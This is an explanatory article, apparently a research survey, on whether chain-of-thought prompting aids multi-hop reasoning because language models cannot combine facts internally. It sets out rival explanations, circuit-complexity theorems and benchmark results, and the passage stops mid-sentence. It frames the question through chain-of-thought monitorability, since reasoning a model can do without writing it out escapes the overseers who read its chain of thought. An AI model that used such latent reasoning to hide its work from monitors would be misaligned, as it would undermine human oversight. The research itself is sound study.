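# Does chain-of-thought prompting improve multi-hop reasoning by writing down facts the model cannot hold internally?

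## The question and the explanations to be tested

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Multi-hop questions require it to chain several facts, with each fact supplying the subject of the next. Models answer these questions more reliably when they first write out the intermediate facts, which is called a chain of thought (CoT). One common explanation is that the model uses the text as memory because it cannot hold the intermediate facts internally. Other explanations differ on what a model can do without writing. This difference matters for supervising AI systems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can do this partly by reading the systems' written reasoning, and one of their two reasons is that models cannot do some tasks without it.

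### One question, answered two ways

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" as its running example. To complete it, a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was Lennon's spouse. Each fact lookup is a hop. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops. The model must identify Lennon before it can look up his spouse.

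*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses two prompts for questions of this kind. One tells the model to give the answer with no other text. The reply is then just "Yoko Ono", and any work involving Lennon took place inside the network. The other prompt asks for a step-by-step answer, and the reply names Lennon before Ono. Latent reasoning means combining the facts inside the network without writing the bridge entity, here Lennon, and "no-CoT" tests require an immediate answer. The usual measure of failure is the compositionality gap, the share of multi-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it answers every single-hop part correctly.

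A correct direct answer may come from a shortcut, which reaches the answer without the intermediate fact, rather than from latent reasoning. Plenty of text mentions "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model may have learned to go straight from one to the other. Biran and colleagues screen for shortcuts with two incomplete prompts. "The spouse of the performer is" omits the song, so a model that still produces Yoko Ono is probably guessing a famous spouse. "The spouse of Imagine is" omits the performer, so a correct answer suggests that the model associates the song directly with Ono. They discard the question if the model gives the correct answer to either prompt. The screen cannot catch a model that memorised the complete two-hop statement from a document, so Balesni and colleagues also train models on facts about invented people.

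### What happens in one forward pass

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; the models that Biran and colleagues examine have between 32 and 80. At each position in the text, every layer adds two terms to the vector it receives:

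xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ − 1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

In this equation, *i* is the position and ℓ is the layer. The term *a* comes from attention, which copies information into position *i* from earlier positions. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The running sum *x* is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since layers exchange information only by adding to it and reading from it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The process from embedding to new token is called a forward pass.

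Facts are stored in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A lookup brings a fact out of the weights and into the residual stream. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces this process for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the final position. Attention in the upper layers then uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, Apple. Other researchers place the storage in the MLPs of the middle layers, while *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) attributes more of the recall in Qwen models to early attention layers, so "the middle layers" is only an approximate location. A lookup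 takes up a stretch of layers and delivers its result partway up the stack, which matters for two-hop questions.

A model that answers the "Imagine" question directly must do two such lookups in one pass. The first can happen at the position of the word "Imagine", where some layer adds a representation of Lennon to the residual stream. Attention carries it to the final position, where the remaining layers must find his spouse. Information moves only upward through the layers or forward to later positions. If the representation of Lennon first appears at layer 20, layer 21 can use it at the same position or any later one, but layer 5 cannot use it at any position.

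Writing removes that restriction. Once the model produces the token "Lennon", that token becomes part of the input and its embedding enters at the first layer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. The second hop becomes a one-hop question about a name in the text.

### Where written steps came from

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before giving an answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad contained the digit and the carry for each column. They reasoned that a model with a fixed number of layers can spend more computation on a harder problem only by writing more tokens. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead put a few worked examples into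 the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, and large models imitated the format without further training. Earlier work, from Ling and colleagues (2017) to Cobbe and colleagues (2021), had trained models to write out rationales for mathematical problems. Developers have since returned to training, and today's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer.

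### Six explanations

When the model writes "Lennon", several things change at once. The name is now in the text, and the model gets another pass through its layers, including the early ones. An internal vector has also become an ordinary input, the text is longer, and two familiar questions have replaced one unusual one. Any of these changes could explain better accuracy. The six explanations below separate them, and more than one may be true.

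#### Explanation 1: the network cannot hold the intermediate fact

On this account, the model never represents Lennon in the residual stream, or loses that representation before the second hop can begin. Nye and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation when they wrote that a scratchpad "removes the need to store all intermediate state in activations", which are the vectors inside the network. If this holds for two-hop questions, a researcher who inspects those vectors during a failed direct answer should find no trace of Lennon, and finding one would count against the explanation.

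The architecture gives some reason to doubt that the model cannot hold these facts internally. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and that the stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions in large models. They also expect heavy demand for that space and report hints that some components clear it. A milder version of the explanation, in which many intermediate results crowd one another out, is therefore more plausible than one in which a single name does not fit.

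Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ask a model to think of a number without saying it, then question it about the number in a later turn. Nothing in the prompt determines the number, so the model has to choose one and retain it. By contrast, the word "Imagine" determines Lennon, so the model can retrieve him again in every forward pass. Failure at the number task is therefore weak evidence for explanation 1.

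#### Explanation 2: the network runs out of serial depth

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer can perform many lookups in parallel, but a lookup that depends on another's result must happen in a later layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token. For a standard transformer, that is the depth of one forward pass, and each written token starts a new pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) expresses the same intuition by describing each written token as "a kind of recurrent state", and other theorists have formalized it as complexity bounds.

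Direct accuracy should then fall as the number of dependent hops grows, and models with more layers should manage longer chains. The number of facts a question needs at once should matter much less. Widespread failure at two hops in an 80-layer model would count against this explanation, because the model would be failing long before it ran out of layers. Direct success on long chains, with shortcuts excluded, would also count against it, because the limit would then be too high to explain why writing helps with short chains.

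#### Explanation 3: the second fact sits in layers already passed

Biran and colleagues propose that a model with enough layers can still fail a two-hop question because the fact needed for the second hop is stored in too early a layer. Suppose that the weights linking Lennon to Ono sit around layer 10, but the first hop doesn't produce Lennon until layer 20. The computation has then already passed the layer where it could use Lennon to retrieve Ono. If the model writes "Lennon" down, that word is processed from the first layer and reaches layer 10, where the link to Ono is stored.

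Balesni and colleagues derive a rough estimate of accuracy from the layer-order explanation. If training stored each fact in one location and scattered the facts evenly over the layers, two facts would be in the right order half the time. Direct accuracy on two-hop questions should then be around 50 per cent if nothing else went wrong, and higher if the network keeps copies of some facts in several places. By the same reasoning, three facts would be in order one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. Order is not the only obstacle if accuracy is far below these figures, or if the model still fails after researchers have trained the two facts into suitable layers.

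Biran and colleagues test the idea with back-patching. They record the vector at a late layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. If the second fact is stored in layers that come too early, some insertions should turn a wrong answer into a correct one. That result would not rule out explanation 2, however, because the inserted vector also passes through more layers.

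#### Explanation 4: later layers cannot use the form in which the fact arrives

Balesni and colleagues suggest another obstacle, which they illustrate with invented people. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, "Hay" is an output, and training shapes the network's vectors so that this token gets a high probability. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is an input, and training adapts the layers to the vectors that the token produces. To say where Russ's spouse was born without first writing the name, the model has to use the output version of "Hay" as an input, and the two versions may not match. Writing the name converts the output version into the input version, because the written token then becomes an input. Elhage and colleagues point out that the matrix that turns vectors into output tokens need not be the inverse of the one that turns tokens into vectors, which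 makes a mismatch plausible.

If the later layers cannot use the bridge entity in its internal form, researchers should still be able to find that entity inside the network, and the model should still answer both single-hop questions. Activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run, can test this explanation. A researcher swaps the vector that encodes Lennon for one that encodes a different singer, taken from a question about a different song. If the answer changes to the other singer's spouse, the later layers can use the internal form. A successful back-patch is also evidence against a strict mismatch, because the early layers receive an internal vector rather than a token.

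#### Explanation 5: extra tokens help whatever they say

Perhaps the steps help only by adding tokens, regardless of what they say. Each additional token gives the network another position at which to run all its layers, and the final position can collect the results through attention. Wei and colleagues considered this possibility, which they called "variable compute". *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studies the purest case, in which the model is given filler tokens, such as rows of dots or other text without content, between the question and the answer.

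Filler tokens can help with work that divides into independent parts. If a task requires adding many pairs of numbers, the model can add a different pair at each dot. Filler cannot lengthen a chain of dependent steps, because a dot does not carry a result from the model's last layer back to its first. The explanation therefore fits a search through many combinations better than it fits the "Imagine" question, although the extra positions might still give the model more chances to look up a fact successfully.

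If Explanation 5 accounts for the whole benefit, filler dots should work as well as real steps, and a false name in the written step should leave the answer unchanged. Explanation 2 implies the reverse for sufficiently serial tasks, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) predicts that accuracy drops back when filler replaces the chain. A more direct test is to write "Paul McCartney" where the model would have written "John Lennon". If the model then names McCartney's spouse, it has used the content of the step. Filler could also account for part of the benefit, in which case the question is how much.

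#### Explanation 6: training showed the facts only separately

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, look to the training data instead of the network. Their example is "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but a page about France seldom describes the climate of Paris. Write A for the country, B for the capital and C for the climate. If B carries everything that A has to say about C, then

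P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Training gives the model good estimates of both factors on the right, because each relates things that appear together in the training data, but a poor estimate of the left-hand side, which the model needs to answer directly. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets the model use the two good estimates one after the other.

If explanation 6 is right, written steps help when the training data consist of overlapping local clusters, and add little when the two ends of the chain often appear together. It would count against this explanation if models answered correctly without written steps when the facts never shared a document, or if writing steps helped a lot when the facts did share one. Correct answers without written steps are harder to interpret when the facts shared a document, because the model may have learned a shortcut from A to C without combining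 the facts. Explanation 6 doesn't specify what goes wrong inside the network when facts appear separately in the training data, so it and explanation 3 or 4 can both be true.

### Holding a fact and using it

The idea that models write down what they cannot hold combines three steps that can fail separately. First, the link between "Imagine" and Lennon must be stored in the weights, and a correct answer to the single-hop question indicates that it is. During the two-hop question, the result of that lookup must also appear in the residual stream, and later layers must then use it to look up Lennon's spouse. In explanation 1, the model fails to hold the result. In explanations 3 and 4, it holds the result but fails to use it for the second lookup. Running out of layers, as in explanation 2, could cause either failure, depending on which step the model has reached when the layers run out.

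The distinction limits what researchers can infer from looking inside a model. If they find Lennon in the model's internal state but the final answer is wrong, that counts against explanation 1 for that question, but it does not explain why the model failed to use him. If the answer is right, the model may still have reached Ono through a shortcut that did not depend on Lennon's vector. To find out, a researcher has to change the vector and see whether the answer changes. Failing to find Lennon does not prove that he is absent, since the network may encode him in a form that the reading method misses.

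## What theorems say about depth and written steps

Explanation 2, that the network runs out of serial depth, is well suited to proof because developers fix the number of layers before training. The proofs show what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, but not whether training would find them.

### Why a fixed number of layers limits serial work

A transformer processes all positions in a layer at the same time, so a 32-layer model does 32 rounds of computation whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

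Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth, the counterpart of serial depth, is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant however long the input is, and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n³. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY on any number of bits. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count and average in a few steps.

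AC⁰ is the smaller class without MAJORITY gates. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two bits, but the depth may grow with log n. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and the usual conjecture is that NC¹ contains more problems.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups according to a long list of instructions, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. A circuit of logarithmic depth can merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds. Nobody knows a method that needs only a constant number of rounds. The problem is NC¹-complete, meaning that every problem in NC¹ can be converted into it with little computation, so a constant-depth method would prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class.

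A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that its depth is fixed and its internal numbers have at most about log n bits, enough to give each of the n positions in the prompt its own number. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each part of each layer and joins the circuits together. The circuits for attention need MAJORITY gates because attention averages over many positions. Since the number of layers is constant, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

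*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the TC⁰ bound still holds if the length of the model's vectors, or the number of filler tokens, grows as a polynomial in n. This bears on two of the rival explanations. If the obstacle were a lack of room for intermediate facts, as in explanation 1, longer vectors should remove it, but they are not enough for problems outside TC⁰. Filler tokens add positions, which is the benefit that explanation 5 proposes, and they are not enough for those problems either.

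### What written steps add

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. Their two tasks are evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations. Both use arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number fits into one token. If transformers have log precision and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then for any depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which no transformer within those limits can give the answer directly. The theorem does not specify that size.

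A small network of fixed size is enough if the model can write out its working. Five layers with five attention heads each can handle arithmetic expressions of any length, and four layers can handle the equations. To evaluate (2 + 5) × (4 − 1) modulo 11, the model writes 7 × (4 − 1), then 7 × 3, then 10. At each step, it carries out one operation and copies the rest. Feng and colleagues attribute the benefit of writing these steps to "effective depth", which grows with the length of the text.

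How much the text helps depends on how many steps the model may write. In their earlier paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, by writing t steps. Each token records what the machine did at one step: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then. The proof assumes idealised attention, in which each head spreads its weight equally over the best-matching positions, and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step.

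In this proof the text serves as memory, which fits explanation 1, but it also carries the machine's latest state back to the first layer. The result on width suggests that this second function is the essential one, because a very wide network of fixed depth has plenty of memory and still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real models do (mostly 16 or 32). Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰. With T steps, they can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, if the length of their vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. The table gives the results for both kinds of precision.

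| Written steps for an input of length n | Constant precision | Log precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in AC⁰ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in AC⁰ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Can track any finite-state process, including the cups | Can track any finite-state process, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Everything that polynomial-size circuits can compute | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

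A logarithmic number of written steps (the second row) adds no power in this sense, even though each step is an extra forward pass, because there are few possible short chains. If each step is one of two symbols, log₂ n steps allow only n different chains. A circuit can examine all n in parallel, check in each whether every symbol is the one the transformer would have written, and take the answer from the one chain that passes. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but the number is still polynomial in n. A logarithmic chain may still make a problem much easier for a particular model.

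### Is TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ still a conjecture?

The log-precision results show that a model cannot track the cups without writing, but only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. AI systems settled so many open problems in 2026 that this condition's status needs checking. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. A proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would have settled it, because P contains NC¹.

Results since then do not appear to include a separation. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an OpenAI model as of 7 October, has 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science, and none of their titles indicates one. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional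 classes. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) contains a new lower bound for unrestricted Boolean circuits, but the bound is only slightly above linear and the problem it applies to is in AC⁰.

As of early December 2026, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is apparently still a conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in a November post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but such a proof need not settle whether TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because both classes lie inside P.

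Theorists continue to build on this assumption. The hardness result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), for example, rests on an assumption of this kind about constant-depth and logarithmic-depth circuits. Feng and colleagues call equality of the two classes "widely regarded as impossible". This consensus is reasonable evidence that the classes differ, but even a widely used assumption can be false. Researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which set a minimum on the time needed to solve a standard logic problem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

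The constant-precision result of Li and colleagues does not depend on the conjecture. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute MAJORITY, and a constant-precision transformer can compute it if it writes enough steps, so writing provably expands what this kind of transformer can compute. However, Kolaitis and Sengupta consider the constant-precision model somewhat less informative because it cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input.

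### Composing two functions in one layer

The results so far concern broad classes of problems. Peng and colleagues (2024) studied composition specifically and proved that a single attention layer cannot compose functions over large domains. Their proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together, and does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

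Suppose a prompt lists n songs with their performers and n performers with their spouses, one fact per token, and then asks for the spouse of one song's performer. The answer must reach the final position through attention. Each attention head computes a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions. The tokens about spouses contribute d numbers to that average, the weighted sum of their vectors, plus one more number, their total weight. If each number has p bits and the layer has H heads, all the information about spouses that reaches the final position fits into H(d + 1)p bits.

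In a single layer, the weights can depend on the song in the question but not on its performer, because the model has not yet looked the performer up. So the same bits have to serve whichever performer the song turns out to have. Anyone who had those bits could work through the n possible performers in turn and recover the whole list of spouses. A list of n entries with n possible values each takes n log₂ n bits to record. The layer must therefore fail on some inputs whenever

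H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left-hand side is 66,048 bits, so the inequality holds when n exceeds about 5,300.

The argument depends on having only one layer. With two, the first can retrieve the performer and the second can then look up that performer's spouse. Writing the performer's name also removes the obstacle. The proof still captures the difference between holding information and identifying which part of it to use. The single layer has to carry the entire list of spouses because it has not yet identified the performer.

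### Eight hops in three doublings

Sanford and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can follow k hops with a depth that grows with the logarithm of k, rather than with k itself, if all the facts are in the prompt. It does this by following links from every entity at once and doubling the length of the links each time.

Suppose nine people, A to I, form a chain in which each fact links one person to the next, and the question is who is eight hops from A. At the start, each person's record contains the next person. In each round, every record copies the entry from the record it currently points to.

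| Round | Length of each link | Record for A | Record for C | Record for E | Record for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hop | B | D | F | H |
| 1 | 2 hops | C | E | G | I |
| 2 | 4 hops | E | G | I | – |
| 3 | 8 hops | I | – | – | – |

In round 1, A's record points to B, whose record contains C, so C becomes A's new entry. In round 2, C's record by then contains E, so A's entry becomes E. In round 3, E's record by then contains I, so A's entry becomes I. Each round doubles the number of hops covered, so three rounds cover eight hops and ten would cover 1,024. A real network also needs a few layers to set up the records and read the question. Most of the work is wasted because the network also computes links for people the question doesn't involve, but it computes all the links in a round in parallel.

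The method works only if every entity has a position where the network can update that entity's record. The "Imagine" question fails this condition because neither Lennon nor Ono appears in the prompt. For facts stored in the weights, k hops would therefore seem to require k lookups in sequence, unless training has stored the combined facts as shortcuts. If each lookup took 15 layers, an 80-layer model could do five.

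### What looping the layers adds

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. It can therefore increase its depth without adding weights or writing text. Merrill and Sabharwal analyse models that repeat the block about log₂ n times for an input of length n. These models can track any finite-state process, the cups included. They can also decide whether a path connects two nodes in a network of n nodes, by the same kind of doubling. One repetition works out which nodes lie within two links of each other, the next does so for four links, and so on:

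path of at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ links from i to j ⇔ for some k, paths of at most 2ᵐ links from i to k and from k to j

If the usual conjectures hold, neither fixed-depth transformers nor transformers that write only about log n steps can solve the path problem at every size. So by this measure, one loop through the layers adds more computational power than one written token, probably because it carries more information forward. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A loop passes on the full vector at every position, and a single vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers holds 131,072 bits.

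A looped transformer can also reproduce any deterministic chain of thought with as many loops as the chain has steps, according to a proof by Saunshi and colleagues cited in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). If another conjecture holds, however, logarithmically many loops are not enough to solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which a polynomial number of written steps can solve.

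Looping also sends a fact found in a late layer back through the block, so it could help with explanation 3 as well as explanation 2. Experiments on looped models trained with two-hop data are relevant to this. Some deployed models reportedly use recurrent depth already.

### How far the theorems apply to real models

The TC⁰ bound concerns inputs of unlimited length, while real models have a fixed number of layers and receive finite prompts. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also calculate how large a problem a given depth can handle. Their path construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph of n nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. Tracking a finite-state process over n symbols needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for about 262,000. They report 107 and 440,000 symbols because they don't round the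 logarithm.

The figures for paths are optimistic for real models, because the construction uses n³ filler tokens (more than two million for 128 nodes) and some of its attention heads can look ahead in the text, which a standard language model's heads cannot do. Two hops, or any other fixed number of hops, require only a simpler circuit that stacks one lookup per hop, so the problem lies inside TC⁰. The theorems rule out direct answers only when the chain grows with the input. They support explanation 2 for long chains and for problems that need many dependent steps, such as bracketed arithmetic, but they do not explain why a model with dozens of layers would fail at two hops.

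In the doubling argument, every round has access to every link because attention can read a fact in the prompt at any layer. But a fact stored in the weights is available only in the layers where training has put it. The proofs let a theorist put each operation in whichever layer needs it, so they assume that the obstacle described in explanation 3 doesn't exist.

What a transformer learns can also differ from what it can express, though sometimes the two agree. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of a task similar to the cups, and recorded how far into a sequence the best model of each size stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. According to the lines they fitted to the results, increasing the depth from 12 to 24 layers extends that distance from about 55 symbols to about 310. Increasing the width of a 6-layer model from 128 to 1,024 extends it only from about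 9 to about 30. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained transformers on permutations, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. A shallow model was enough with written steps, but without them the models needed many layers or failed altogether.

These experiments gave the models far more help than ordinary text does. In Merrill and Sabharwal's task, the model received the correct running result after every symbol, so each long sequence also included the answers to all the shorter problems within it. By contrast, a sentence stating that Yoko Ono was the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" gives the model a target for the final answer but not for the intermediate step of identifying Lennon as the performer.

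## Accuracy with and without written steps

The theorems do not rule out a model with dozens of layers answering a two-hop question directly. To test whether existing models do, researchers ask them two-hop questions with and without written steps. They also ask each single-hop question separately to check that the model knows the facts.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities, such as the calling code of the country where a person was born. As a formula:

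gap = 1 − (questions with both parts and the whole right) ÷ (questions with both parts right)

If a model can answer both parts of 500 two-hop questions separately but answers only 350 of the full questions correctly, its gap is 30 per cent. The gap excludes questions that the model fails because it never learned one of the facts.

Larger GPT-3 models did not have a smaller gap, because they improved faster at single-hop questions than at two-hop ones. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) concludes from this that the ability to reason does not depend on model size, but later measurements suggest that this is too strong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country a park is in. The gap fell from 72 per cent at 1 billion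 parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion in the Llama 3 family, and from 74 per cent at 1 billion to 49 per cent at 32 billion in the OLMo 2 family. The improvement slowed as the models grew, with none between the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one.

These figures are averages over tasks that differ widely. On a wider set of 18 tasks, the gap for a 3-billion-parameter Llama ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. Across tasks, accuracy on the parts had zero correlation with accuracy on the whole.

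The amount of training may matter as well. In a test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model scored at least 99 per cent when asked for a person's birth year. When the answer could be reached only through a second person, most models scored close to random guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

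Writing the intermediate steps narrows the gap. Press and colleagues proposed self-ask, a prompt that has the model write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original question. A search engine can also supply the intermediate answers. Self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three multi-hop benchmarks.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49 per cent for GPT-4o, and 31 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 against 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The OpenAI comparison is hard to interpret because written reasoning may not be the only difference between the two models, and the company has not published how they differ.

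### How shortcuts inflate scores

A model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut is scored as if it had combined two facts, which makes the gap between accuracy with and without written steps look smaller than it is. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut. A subject-object shortcut links the first entity directly to the answer, as with "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. In a relation-object shortcut, the model can guess the answer from the wording of the question alone. For example, a model completing a sentence that ends in "the country of" will often be right if it guesses the United States.

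Yang and colleagues checked whether the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues allowed the first kind of shortcut. They searched Dolma, a public training corpus with more than 4 billion documents, for any document that mentioned both the celebrity and the answer. They found one for 85 per cent of the questions, including all of those about the capital of a celebrity's country and even a fifth of those about the country's name in Urdu. Such a document makes a shortcut possible, though it does not prove that a model used one. Because shortcuts were possible, the original measurements probably understated the gap.

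To exclude such cases, Yang and colleagues built a question set called SOCRATES. They started with pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped any question whose first and last entities appeared together in six training corpora totaling about 4.8 billion documents. These corpora stood in for the training data of most of the models tested, because developers rarely publish that data. A check with Google Search gave similar results for the question types on which models did well.

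Some questions passed this test but were still too easy. A model can guess from the name "University of Washington" that the university is in the United States, so it needs to recall only one fact to answer a question about that country's anthem. Yang and colleagues removed such questions by asking two other models to guess the country from the name alone. They kept cases such as the actor Natalie Portman, whose name does not suggest that she was born in Israel.

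When scoring each model, they also used the incomplete prompts of Biran and colleagues to remove questions that the model could guess. They discarded answers in which the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge entity before the final answer.

### What remains without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions. Their score is the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly, counting only those where it also answers both parts correctly on their own. This equals one minus the compositionality gap. Without written steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4 per cent and GPT-4o scored 7.6 per cent. With CoT, GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent. Models almost never answered a question correctly without CoT but incorrectly with it.

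The direct scores depended heavily on the bridge entity:

| Type of bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | GPT-4o, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and a typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. Year questions make up 96 per cent of SOCRATES because the filter removed most of the others, so the overall score is weak evidence about other kinds of bridge. The high score for countries is based on at most 166 questions, but the difference between the two types is far too large to be due to sampling chance. With CoT, their scores were much closer.

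Both types need two lookups, so the number of hops cannot explain the difference. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in the training data. That would fit explanation 6, in which models struggle to combine facts that appeared only separately in training. The filter may also have missed some shortcuts. For example, a document may connect a university's city with the anthem without naming the university.

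Yang and colleagues built a second set with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters against shortcuts, and models answering directly scored about three times as high on it. Larger models did only modestly better on SOCRATES, with GPT-4o beating the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points.

The study's strongest evidence of latent reasoning comes from a small model, OLMo 7B. Its developers published all its training data in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the first and last entities never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 two-hop questions whose component facts OLMo learned during training, and whose answers it was unlikely to guess, it answered 13 correctly at some stage. In 12 of those cases, it learned both single facts before the combination. A shortcut learned from seeing the two entities together cannot explain these answers, but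 there are few of them.

### Chaining unrelated facts

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to combine facts that few documents would mention together. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) builds on a test of this kind by Ryan Greenblatt, who used numbers to join unrelated subjects. One of Greenblatt's questions is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, element 86.

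Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in Congress. A template then uses that number to form a second question. The answer can be the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the United States in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus that number. A third hop can be about the state's flower or motto, or the year or day of the month when the winner was born. Some of these answers are also numbers and can start another hop.

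Greenblatt chose templates with many possible final and intermediate answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 per cent of the time at either step. He also avoided phrases that are effectively another name for the bridge entity. For instance, "the 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a model may hardly need a lookup to connect the two.

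Lack of knowledge was not the obstacle. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. When models had to answer at once, without filler tokens (which raise the scores), the results were much lower:

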